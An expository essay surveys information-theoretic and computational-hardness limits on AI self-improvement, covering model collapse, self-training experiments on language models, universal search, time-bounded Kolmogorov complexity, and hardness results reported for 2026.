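Li and colleagues saw a closed loop fail when they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts. The model had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, then decide whether a reply met those requirements. After each round it accepted fewer of the same replies, and it eventually rejected nearly all of them, though its criticisms looked reasonable at every stage.

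This is consistent with the inequality but doesn't follow from it. A closed loop can't gain information, but that would also be true if the judge had become more lenient or stayed the same. The account comes from unfinished work and gives no acceptance rates, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

In another of their projects, models trained with rewards from a noisy judge still did well on unfamiliar tasks. When the judge scored 1,000 replies 16 times each against lists of requirements, it gave the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24% of the replies. Li and colleagues think the random errors averaged out, whereas the first judge's errors built up from round to round. The two projects also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in results comes from keeping the judge fixed.

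### What a model gains by imitating itself

Zenil and colleagues reach a related limit without using the data-processing inequality. Suppose a model assigns probabilities Q to texts, and a successor R trains on samples from Q. The successor's average loss is

E[log 1/R(X)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

where X is a text drawn from Q. The first term doesn't depend on R, and the second is zero only when R and Q are the same. So with unlimited samples and perfect training, the best possible successor is an exact copy. The procedure never moves the model in any direction, whether towards better answers or worse ones.

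With finite samples the copy is imperfect, and repeated copying tends to reduce variety. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple model that is just a table of probabilities. In each round it draws N samples and adopts their frequencies as its new probabilities. Let V be the chance that two independent draws from the table differ. On average,

V after a round = (1 − 1/N) · V before it

Average variety halves after 69 rounds with 100 samples a round, and after about 693,000 rounds with a million. If the number of samples per round stays fixed, the table eventually assigns all its probability to a single outcome. This is a simple version of model collapse, the gradual degradation that can occur when generative models train on earlier models' output.

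Real data can prevent this, even if its share falls towards zero, as long as it doesn't fall too quickly. Suppose each round mixes a fraction of the true distribution into the model, and ignore sampling noise. If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the model's original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the fractions shrink too quickly, and about half the original error never goes away.

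The self-imitation result holds only while the successor's target is the model's own distribution. A test that rejects some outputs changes the target. If a model's output passes with probability p, and the successor trains only on outputs that pass, the new target is

Q′(y) = Q(y)/p if y passes, and 0 otherwise

KL(Q′‖Q) = log 1/p

For example, if a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the new target is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, away from the current model. A successor that matched the target would solve the problem every time, even though the current model wrote all the training data.

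Zenil and colleagues accept this and don't regard such loops as closed. A chess program can generate all its own games, but the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject a bad proof even if the model gave it a high confidence score. They argue only that imitation alone provides no direction for improvement, and that claim still holds.

### A proof checker that adds no information

Li and colleagues also count a proof checker as an external signal. But under their formula, the checker adds nothing if the model already has the checker's code.

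Suppose a model has the axioms of some branch of mathematics and the code of a program that checks proofs. Let X be the complete list of statements, up to some length, that have a proof. The axioms determine this list, so X has only one possible value and its entropy is zero. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, which means that

I(X; Z_t) = 0 and I(X; S|Z_t) = 0

for every model and after every round. A model that has never proved anything has the same score as one that can prove every statement on the list. The bound reduces to 0 ≤ 0, which is true but says nothing about whether the model can improve.

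One way to rescue the bound is to treat the axioms as a random draw, X, from a large collection. A model that has seen the axioms already has all the information about X, so the checker's verdicts still can't add any. A model that hasn't seen them can learn about them from the verdicts, but only up to the entropy of X. If that entropy is 100,000 bits, a billion verdicts can provide at most 100,000 bits about X, even if the model keeps proving harder theorems long after it has identified the axioms.

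The data-processing inequality applies to true probabilities, which are all 0 or 1 for mathematical statements. We could also treat the theorems as uncertain, since nobody knows them all in advance, but those probabilities would describe an observer with limited computing power.

Loops with a known checker have improved AI systems many times, although the formal criterion classes them as closed and therefore unable to improve. AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess from the start, so self-play gave it no information about them, but it learned to play far better. Li and colleagues also list successes in mathematics and computer science. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In LegoNE, language models propose algorithms for finding approximate equilibria in games, and a formal analyser certifies each one's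 worst-case performance. LegoNE found algorithms with better guarantees than any that people had designed, although the definitions of a game and an equilibrium already determined how good every possible algorithm was.

Bounded measures do register these gains. For an observer with limited time, searching for a proof is a kind of preprocessing that can raise V-information about whether a statement is provable. Training on the proof can then make similar proofs easier to find.

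Li and colleagues use a different quantity, I(Y;S|Q), to measure how efficiently a model learns from a signal. It is the information that a verdict S gives about Y, the model's own answer to a question Q. If a checker accepts one attempt in 100, each verdict provides about 0.08 bits. This is positive even when the model has the checker's code, because an attempt is random until the model makes it. The ceiling on I(X;Z_t) doesn't apply to these bits because they are about the model's attempts rather than an unknown fact. The checker helps by providing a fixed standard for selecting attempts, so it doesn't have to contain any information that the model lacks.

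The AI proofs of 2026 show how much can remain to be found in axioms everyone already has. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The axioms already implied this answer, but mathematicians had not found it in 80 years.

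The disproof refutes the idea that a fixed set of axioms leaves nothing worth learning, but it is much weaker evidence about self-training. A language model starts with a great deal of human mathematics, and we can't tell from a single proof how much of its ability came from training on its own attempts, or how far a model could improve in a closed loop.

### Facts about the world

The ceiling does hold for facts that a model's data and rules don't determine. Suppose a model sees 100 tosses of a biased coin, of which 60 are heads. It estimates the coin's bias at 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The model then generates a million simulated tosses, of which 60% are heads. A statistician who mistook these for real tosses would calculate a standard error of only 0.05 points. But the coin's true bias is as uncertain as before, and no further computation on the same 100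 tosses can reduce that uncertainty.

Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in chemistry, in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*. They wanted to estimate how the energy gap between two electronic states of a molecular system fluctuates over time. This normally requires long simulations of all the atoms, because the error falls only with the square root of the amount of data. They trained generative models on short simulations, then used the models to produce more trajectories with little computation.

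The synthetic trajectories helped at first. When the generative model was trained on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation, the estimates were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of direct simulation, which is 2.5 to 5 times as much data. That much more data would normally make the error 1.6 to 2.2 times smaller. Beyond a certain number of synthetic trajectories, the error stopped falling. Huang and colleagues attribute this floor to the information in the training data and the quality of the generative model.

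The early gain doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. The original trajectories may contain more information about the system than direct averaging extracts, and a model with suitable assumptions can extract more of it.

The example also shows that the ceiling depends on what the observer already has. The generative model had only the trajectories, which left the system's long-run behaviour partly unknown. For someone with the simulation code, the same behaviour follows from known equations, and running the code for longer would get past the floor. But a longer run would reveal more only about the simulated molecules, and if the equations misdescribe real molecules, only an experiment can correct them.

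### Evidence from language models

Training a language model involves both kinds of learning, because text contains facts about the world and patterns that a model can work out with more computation. Experiments on self-training suggest that ordinary training leaves much of both unused.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tests what a model can gain from a fixed collection of documents. The method learns how the documents relate to each other, uses those relations to write new ones, and trains a model on the real and synthetic documents together. The baseline model trains on the real documents repeatedly, and an "oracle" model trains on up to 20 times as many distinct real documents. All three use the same amount of computation.

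On average, the synthetic documents gave about 43% of the oracle's improvement in question answering. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports shares of 42% to 48% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 58% for one with 6 billion. The larger model may be better at using the method, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The gains in predicting new text were less consistent. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) for models trained on about 200 billion and one trillion tokens.

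| Test text | Scale | Repeated documents | With synthetic documents | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 200 billion | 5.74 | 5.21 | 4.72 |
| OpenWebText2 | 1 trillion | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.39 |
| LAMBADA | 200 billion | 6.87 | 6.02 | 5.01 |
| LAMBADA | 1 trillion | 4.33 | 4.30 | 4.11 |

Synthetic documents closed about half the gap to the oracle at the smaller scale, but only about a sixth at the larger scale. Accuracy on questions still improved at the larger scale, rising by 1.62 percentage points on the ARC-Challenge test, compared with 3.84 for the oracle.

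These results are consistent with the ceiling. The real documents remain available throughout, so the relevant limit is the information in those documents rather than in an earlier model. Training on them repeatedly leaves some of that information unused, and writing new documents based on them helps the model extract more. The synthetic text can't provide a fact that the originals neither state nor imply. The oracle's remaining lead may come partly from such facts, but it could also come from limits of the method.

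In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, without the original documents. They had small language models write text from only the marker that begins a document, with no prompts, verifiers, reward models or teachers. The models then made 40 training passes over about 5 million tokens of this text.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. Training on the same amount of ordinary text didn't produce those improvements. Some of the gains were temporary. In one setting, the score on school mathematics problems rose sharply, then fell back towards its starting point. The same procedure didn't improve another small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, in mathematics and made its code substantially worse, while its scores on multiple-choice comprehension tests improved only modestly.

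Qwen's gains only appear to contradict the closed-loop bound and the self-imitation result. The bound limits what an observer with unlimited time could work out about X from the model's weights, not how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If it learned to always give its most common answer, it would be right every time, without any new information from outside. Alemohammad and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, in which self-training brings out abilities that the model acquired earlier but doesn't fully use.

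The self-imitation result requires more care. If a model trains on an unlimited number of its own samples, the average push on its weights is exactly zero:

E[∇ log Q(X)] = 0

Here X is a sample from Q, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise X's log-probability. The average is zero because probabilities add up to 1, so making some texts more likely makes others less likely. Qwen's gains must therefore come from the experiment's departures from perfect imitation. It reused a small sample many times, limited the length of each text and removed texts that overlapped with the tests. Some runs also changed the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. It isn't clear which departures produced the gains.

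Other results from the same experiments fit poorly with the idea that a model improves only by taking in information. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned more from its own text than from text by Qwen3-8B, a much stronger model whose text presumably contained more to learn. In an experiment with the Pythia family of models, self-training reduced verbatim recall of memorised passages by over 95%, while test scores held steady or rose. The models seem to have lost information about their training data without becoming less capable.

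Gains of this kind probably run out. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) attributes self-improvement to the gap between how well a model solves problems and how well it judges solutions. In its experiments across several models and datasets, accuracy approached a limit exponentially. If each round closed half the remaining distance to the limit, ten rounds would close 99.9% of the original distance. The paper argues that a little outside data could raise the limit by improving the model's judgment.

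Zhang and Du (2025), in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, claim to prove a more fundamental limit, that self-generated data can't expand a model's capability. They represent a model by the features it computes from its input, and define its span as the set of all weighted sums of these features. Any text the model generates has features inside this span, so they conclude that training on that text can adjust the weights but can't add new features.

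However, Zhang and Du define the span using every possible input, so text written by people falls inside it too. Their argument would also prove that a model can't learn new features from human text. It actually shows that a model with fixed features can't gain new ones from any data. For example, logistic regression can't learn XOR from any training examples, whoever chose them, but a network with a hidden layer can, because training changes its features. Zhang and Du acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover some changes that alter a model's features, such as changes to its architecture. Their result therefore gives no reason to think that self-generated data are subject to a special limit.

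### Which ceilings still apply

Mahoney's bound fails as a limit on ability, because a program can become much faster and more capable while its complexity hardly changes. It does limit how many facts a program can learn about the outside world without outside input, since even a billion rounds of self-improvement can add no more than a few dozen bits of such information. The bound by Li and colleagues holds for these facts too, but it sets no useful limit when known rules determine the answers. The self-imitation result is also still valid, but it doesn't apply once a loop selects some of its outputs over others.

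The main question, then, is whether the standard for success is itself an unknown fact. A proof checker's standard is fully available from the start. The judge that drifted had to decide whether replies met users' requirements, and what a user wants is a fact about that person. The model could become more consistent by its own standards without learning more about the users.

This distinction also makes it hard to extend success in chess or mathematics to improvement in general. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system must also improve its evaluator if it keeps expanding into new areas. In an unfamiliar area of science, for instance, it would have to decide what to measure and which experiments could prove it wrong. Li and colleagues similarly expect progress to depend on how much researchers can reliably verify, and think this may matter more than additional data or computing power.

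When the rules are known and a reliable checker exists, no information ceiling prevents a system from improving through its own attempts. The system still has to find attempts that pass the check, and the computation needed for that search can also limit improvement.

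## Does computational hardness set the limit instead?

Given unlimited time, a system with known rules and a reliable checker could find everything that follows from the rules. Any real system has limited computation, which suggests that a self-improving system can get only as far as that computation allows, starting from the data, rules and programs it already has. Unlike the classical information ceilings, this limit would rise whenever the system got more computation. The size of the rise would depend on how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

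### What a larger budget buys

Suppose a puzzle hides h bits, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. The computation needed is then proportional to 2^h, and 1,000 times more computation handles only about 10 more hidden bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. Networks that had to predict rule 30 from partly hidden rows seemed to need computation that grew exponentially in this way. If the computation needed grows with the cube of the problem's size instead, 1,000 times more allows problems ten times larger.

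For a system that can currently solve problems of size 100 at most, the table gives the largest size it could solve with more computing power.

| Cost of a problem of size n | Budget doubled | Budget 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| n | 200 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 126 | 1,000 |
| 2^(n/2) | 102 | 120 |
| 2^n | 101 | 110 |

In the last row, if the budget doubled every year, the system would gain one hidden bit a year, so exponential growth in computing power would bring only linear progress.

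Better algorithms also let an observer do more with the same computing budget, but sometimes only a little more. In the Subset Sum problem, we have n numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to a given target. For decades the fastest general methods took about 2^(n/2) steps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of theoretical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, includes a method that takes 2^(0.49n) steps. For 100 numbers, ignoring constant factors, the new method is twice as fast, which is equivalent to doubling the budget.

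### Searching through every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single short program that solves any problem with checkable answers almost as fast as the best program for that problem, up to a constant factor. The method, universal search, runs all possible programs side by side. A program of ℓ bits gets about 2^−ℓ of the computing time, and the search stops when some program prints an answer that passes the check. If a solver A has ℓ(A) bits and takes time T_A on a problem x, then universal search takes at most about

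T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x)

The factor 2^ℓ(A) stays the same however large the problem gets, but it can be enormous. If A is 30 bits long and runs in one second, the search could take 34 years. If A is 100 bits long, which is far shorter than most useful programs, the search could take 4 × 10^22 years.

This search already includes every program that a self-improving system could become. So if we ignore constant factors, as complexity theorists usually do, no amount of self-improvement on checkable problems can beat a fixed program that was available at the start. What people would call improvement on these problems is a change in the constant factor. Most hardness theorems ignore constant factors too, so it is hard to derive a limit on self-improvement from them.

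Hardness can still make some problems infeasible for every successor. If the only way to break a cipher with a 256-bit key is to try the keys, a system can't get around that by rewriting itself, because the assumption covers every attacker, including all the system's later versions. If the assumption allows attackers an advice string, it also covers whatever those versions gain from training.

### Experience as saved search time

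Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, use universal search to explain what a system with a reliable checker gains from experience. Such a system can eventually find an answer without training data, so the classical measures assign the data no value, even though it can save time.

Let h be a sequence of steps that solves a task, T(h) the number of steps, and ν(h) the probability that a model assigns to the sequence. Achille and Soatto measure the cost of finding h by what they call its proper time:

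τ = T(h) / ν(h)

Dividing by the probability prevents lucky guesses from counting as progress. A program that must find n hidden bits by brute force could guess the first k bits and try all 2^(n−k) possibilities for the rest. Successful runs would be shorter by a factor of 2^k, but only one run in 2^k would succeed, so the proper time is 2^n either way.

Training on past solutions D changes the probability of h to ν(h|D), which gives

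log speed-up = log ν(h|D) − log ν(h)

The right-hand side is the number of bits that D saves the model in encoding h. If training raises the probability of a solution from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the search becomes a million times faster and the saving is about 20 bits. Achille and Soatto note that a hint with 10 relevant bits can make a search about 1,024 times faster, so each useful bit helps as much as doubling the available computing power.

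A self-improving system can avoid the last row of the table if it can check parts of a solution separately. Suppose the system has to find 60 bits. Finding them all at once takes up to 2^60 attempts, or about 10^18. If a checker can confirm each block of 20 bits separately, the system needs only three searches of up to 2^20 attempts each, or about 3 million in total. Mathematicians shorten their search in a similar way when they prove a theorem through a series of lemmas. A good cipher prevents this because testing a key doesn't reveal whether part of it is correct.

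Achille and Soatto also derive an upper limit on how much time experience can save. Suppose a process q generates the past solutions and the new one independently. Past solutions can help only through what they reveal about q, so by the data-processing inequality, the log speed-up is at most K(q), the length of the shortest program for q. If a self-improving system sets its own exercises, q is the program that generates them, which may be short. The limit therefore resembles Mahoney's bound restated in terms of time.

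However, the proof measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, so it describes a model that already exploits every pattern any program could find, no matter how long the program runs. An actual model can gain far more. Suppose the solution to every task is the first million binary digits of pi, which a short program can generate. An untrained model that treats all million-bit strings as equally likely gives this solution a probability of 2^−1,000,000. After seeing it once, the model could give it a probability close to 1. The log speed-up is then about a million bits, although K(q) may be only a few hundred bits. Like the older ceilings, this one depends on an observer with unlimited computing power.

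For data from the real world, Achille and Soatto don't expect a fixed limit at all. They assume that the information shared by two neighbouring passages of n tokens grows in proportion to n^β, with β about 0.8 for language. For a solution of T steps and a much larger training set of n tokens, they derive

log speed-up = T^β − β·T / n^(1−β)

up to a constant factor. They estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens call for roughly 100,000 tokens of training data. Putting those numbers into the formula gives about half the largest possible log speed-up, and 10 million tokens give 80%. Achille and Soatto call their estimate a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch. The formula also assumes that the training data and the new task come from the same source, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that trains on its own text.

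They warn that a system with enough computing power could score perfectly by brute force without learning anything it could reuse. They would therefore judge progress by success per unit of computation, not by accuracy alone. Their theory does not cover tasks where the system must also learn what counts as success.

### Finding the shortest fast description

Experience saves the most time when a system finds the best description of its data. Cryptography implies that no efficient method can always do this. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved the connection in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). They used time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Their theorem is an equivalence:

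one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average

It holds for every polynomial t(n) that is at least slightly larger than n, such as 1.1·n. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

One direction of the proof builds a one-way function from the problem of computing K^t. The function f takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. f is easy to compute, but anyone who could invert it could also find K^t(x), by using the inverter to look for a 1-bit program that prints x, then a 2-bit program, and so on until it found one. So if K^t is hard to compute, f must be hard to invert.

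The theorem ties learning closely to cryptography, but it limits a learner less than it might seem to. If p(n) is n², an algorithm could still be right about all but one in a million strings of 1,000 bits. The theorem also concerns strings chosen uniformly at random, almost all of which, unlike real data, have no pattern to find. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) covers other kinds of data. It proves that one-way functions exist if and only if an efficient program can sample some distribution whose strings are hard, on average, to compress almost optimally. But that distribution could be one that a cryptographer designed to be difficult. Neither theorem implies that text, chess games or a system's own programs are hard to compress.

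A system's starting point also matters in a way the classical theory misses. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts a 1993 proof by Longpré and Mocas that if one-way functions exist, symmetry of information fails for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Take a one-way permutation f, a random string x, and y = f(x). A short, fast program turns x into y. Suppose an equally fast program of at most c·log n bits could turn y back into x. There are only about n^c programs that short, so an attacker could run them all on y, apply f to each output and see which one gives y. That would invert f efficiently, so for nearly every x no such program exists, whatever the constant c. This is the single-string counterpart of Finzi and colleagues' result about predicting data in two different orders.

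For a self-improving system, "what it already has" therefore depends on the form of the information as well as its content. Although the strings x and y determine each other, a system that holds x can quickly compute y, while one that holds only y may never find x.

### Enough data but too little computation

In some learning problems, an efficient learner needs much more data to find the answer than a learner with unlimited computing power would. Statisticians call this difference a statistical–computational gap. Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is a standard example. Suppose we measure 10,000 variables, such as the activity of genes, and want to find the 50 that vary together while the rest are noise.

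A learner with unlimited time could test every group of 50 variables, of which there are more than 10^135. With k related variables among p, that learner needs a number of samples roughly proportional to k·log p. For standard efficient methods the number grows like k², so for k = 50 they may need tens of times as much data. In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed that no efficient method can close this gap if a well-known conjecture about finding hidden groups in random networks is true.

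Parity learning gives a limit that doesn't rely on any conjecture. The learner has to find a secret string s of n bits. Each example consists of a random string r and the parity bit r·s, the same kind of bit that Goldreich and Levin's generator uses. A few more than n examples almost always determine s, and a learner can solve for it with linear algebra in about n³ steps. This method has to store about n² bits, or a million bits when n is 1,000. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory, or 40,000 bits when n is 1,000, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. His proof holds even if the learner can do unlimited computation between examples, so the limit comes from memory alone. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes another result of this type, for a problem in which the learner fits a linear formula to noise-free data.

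A little noise makes parity learning much harder. If 10% of the parity bits are wrong, about 1,900 examples still contain enough information to determine a 1,000-bit secret. The linear algebra no longer works, though, because combining equations also combines their errors. Cryptographers have long assumed that no efficient method exists.

These gaps matter most to a system that can't collect new data. A laboratory short of computing power could take more samples until an efficient method worked. A closed loop has only its original samples, and synthetic copies don't count as new ones.

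### Hardness results from 2026

Most of these limits, apart from Raz's theorem, assume that some problem is hard, and most of those assumptions are unproven. In 2026, AI systems confirmed one important conjecture about hardness, refuted another, and found unexpected weaknesses in deployed cryptography.

The most basic assumption is that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for everything in NP. Whether P equals NP is still unknown, and Yam News listed the question among the unsolved Millennium Prize problems in late November 2026.

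The confirmed conjecture is Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. An internal OpenAI model proved it, and OpenAI released the proof on October 6, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than semidefinite programming, a standard technique, already gives.

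In the Max-Cut problem, for example, we divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard technique guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Guaranteeing 87.9% on every network is now known to be NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no efficient program can guarantee that much, including any that a self-improving system writes. This limit is about as precise as hardness limits get, but it concerns the worst network anyone could construct. On the networks that come up in practice, a program may often do much better.

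The refuted conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. In late October OpenAI and then Anthropic proved this false. Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For n variables and m conditions, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

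(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n / √log n)

The O(…) notation omits constant factors. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below c·n for every positive constant c. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof (Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

The fraction shrinks very slowly. Even if we set the hidden constant to 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n, compared with n for trying every combination. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the actual algorithm does only exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

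If someone had used ETH in September 2026 to prove a limit on self-improving AI, the proof would no longer have held by November, even though OpenAI's algorithm wouldn't have helped any computer solve a single extra formula. Researchers had derived many hardness results from ETH, including one implying that the obvious way to search a network for k mutually linked points is essentially the best. Fortnow points out that such conclusions could still be true, but they now need a different proof. The new algorithm doesn't speed up Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

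In cryptography the change was more practical. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on two algorithms. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither affected systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

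The companies didn't name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses are part of the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

These weaknesses show that a limit is unreliable when its only support is that nobody has found a faster method. The problems behind the affected algorithms were never as hard as people had assumed, though one-way functions may still exist. For a system that can search for new algorithms itself, the apparent limit may mostly reflect what earlier researchers had tried.

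### Worst cases and particular problems

A hardness theorem implies that no efficient method solves every problem in a family, or in some cases that none solves a typical one. A self-improving system needs to solve only the problems it meets, and these often have structure that makes them easier. Engineers routinely use 3-SAT programs to check chip designs with hundreds of thousands of variables, though the same programs can fail on random formulas with only a few hundred.

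Proving theorems is hard in this sense, because deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard. An AI system nevertheless found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is a theorem about hardness. The general problem may well be intractable, but mathematicians choose their questions from a tiny and unusual part of it, and previous mathematics provides many of the useful bits.

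Similarly, Fortnow observed in 2022 that many of the benefits people had expected if P equalled NP were arriving through machine learning, while cryptography remained secure. He called this fortunate combination "Optiland". The December findings weaken the part about cryptography, but the contrast mostly still holds, and we would expect it if the useful problems and the hard ones overlap only a little. For example, finding a better training method or a new drug doesn't usually require inverting a one-way function.

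The two can still overlap. Fortnow cites a result by Kearns and Valiant that an efficient method for learning circuits in general would break cryptography. So if the cryptography is sound, some structure will stay hidden from any efficient learner. A system studying another program's encrypted messages would run into this limit at once, but it is much less clear how often a system studying nature or its own code would.

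A self-improving system can also enlarge its computing budget by writing faster code, designing better chips or earning money to buy more of them. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much faster each one makes the system. Suppose the first improvement takes a day to find, and each later one takes twice as much searching as the one before. If every improvement makes the system 10% faster, the tenth takes about 217 days to find. If every improvement makes it 2.5 times faster, the tenth takes about three hours, and an endless series of improvements would be over within five days, which is absurd, so the rates couldn't stay constant for long. The theory of hardness doesn't supply either rate or show when they would change.

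### What a numerical limit would require

To quantify hardness, a theorem would first need a precise description of the problems a self-improving system has to solve and how often each kind comes up. It would also need a lower bound on the computation needed to solve typical problems from that collection, at the sizes real systems meet. The bound would have to include constant factors, because universal search leaves only those to improve on checkable problems. It would also have to hold for a solver that has learned from its earlier successes, since 10 useful bits from experience help as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power. Finally, the theorem would have to quantify how much each improvement adds to the computing power available for finding the next one.

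None of the results above meets all these requirements. Liu and Pass's theorem covers typical strings, but only random ones. The Max-Cut limit is an exact number, but it applies to the worst case and assumes that P ≠ NP. Raz's theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it concerns one artificial problem and limited memory. Achille and Soatto account for experience, but their formula measures how much time experience saves and puts no lower bound on the time still needed.

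Combining these partial results would also be hard. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets Liu and Pass's theorem as a limit on the information that efficient procedures can recover, but cautions that results of this kind "retain distinct resource models and quantifiers". A bound on memory doesn't translate into a bound on time, and a theorem about some distribution doesn't apply to the one that a particular system faces.
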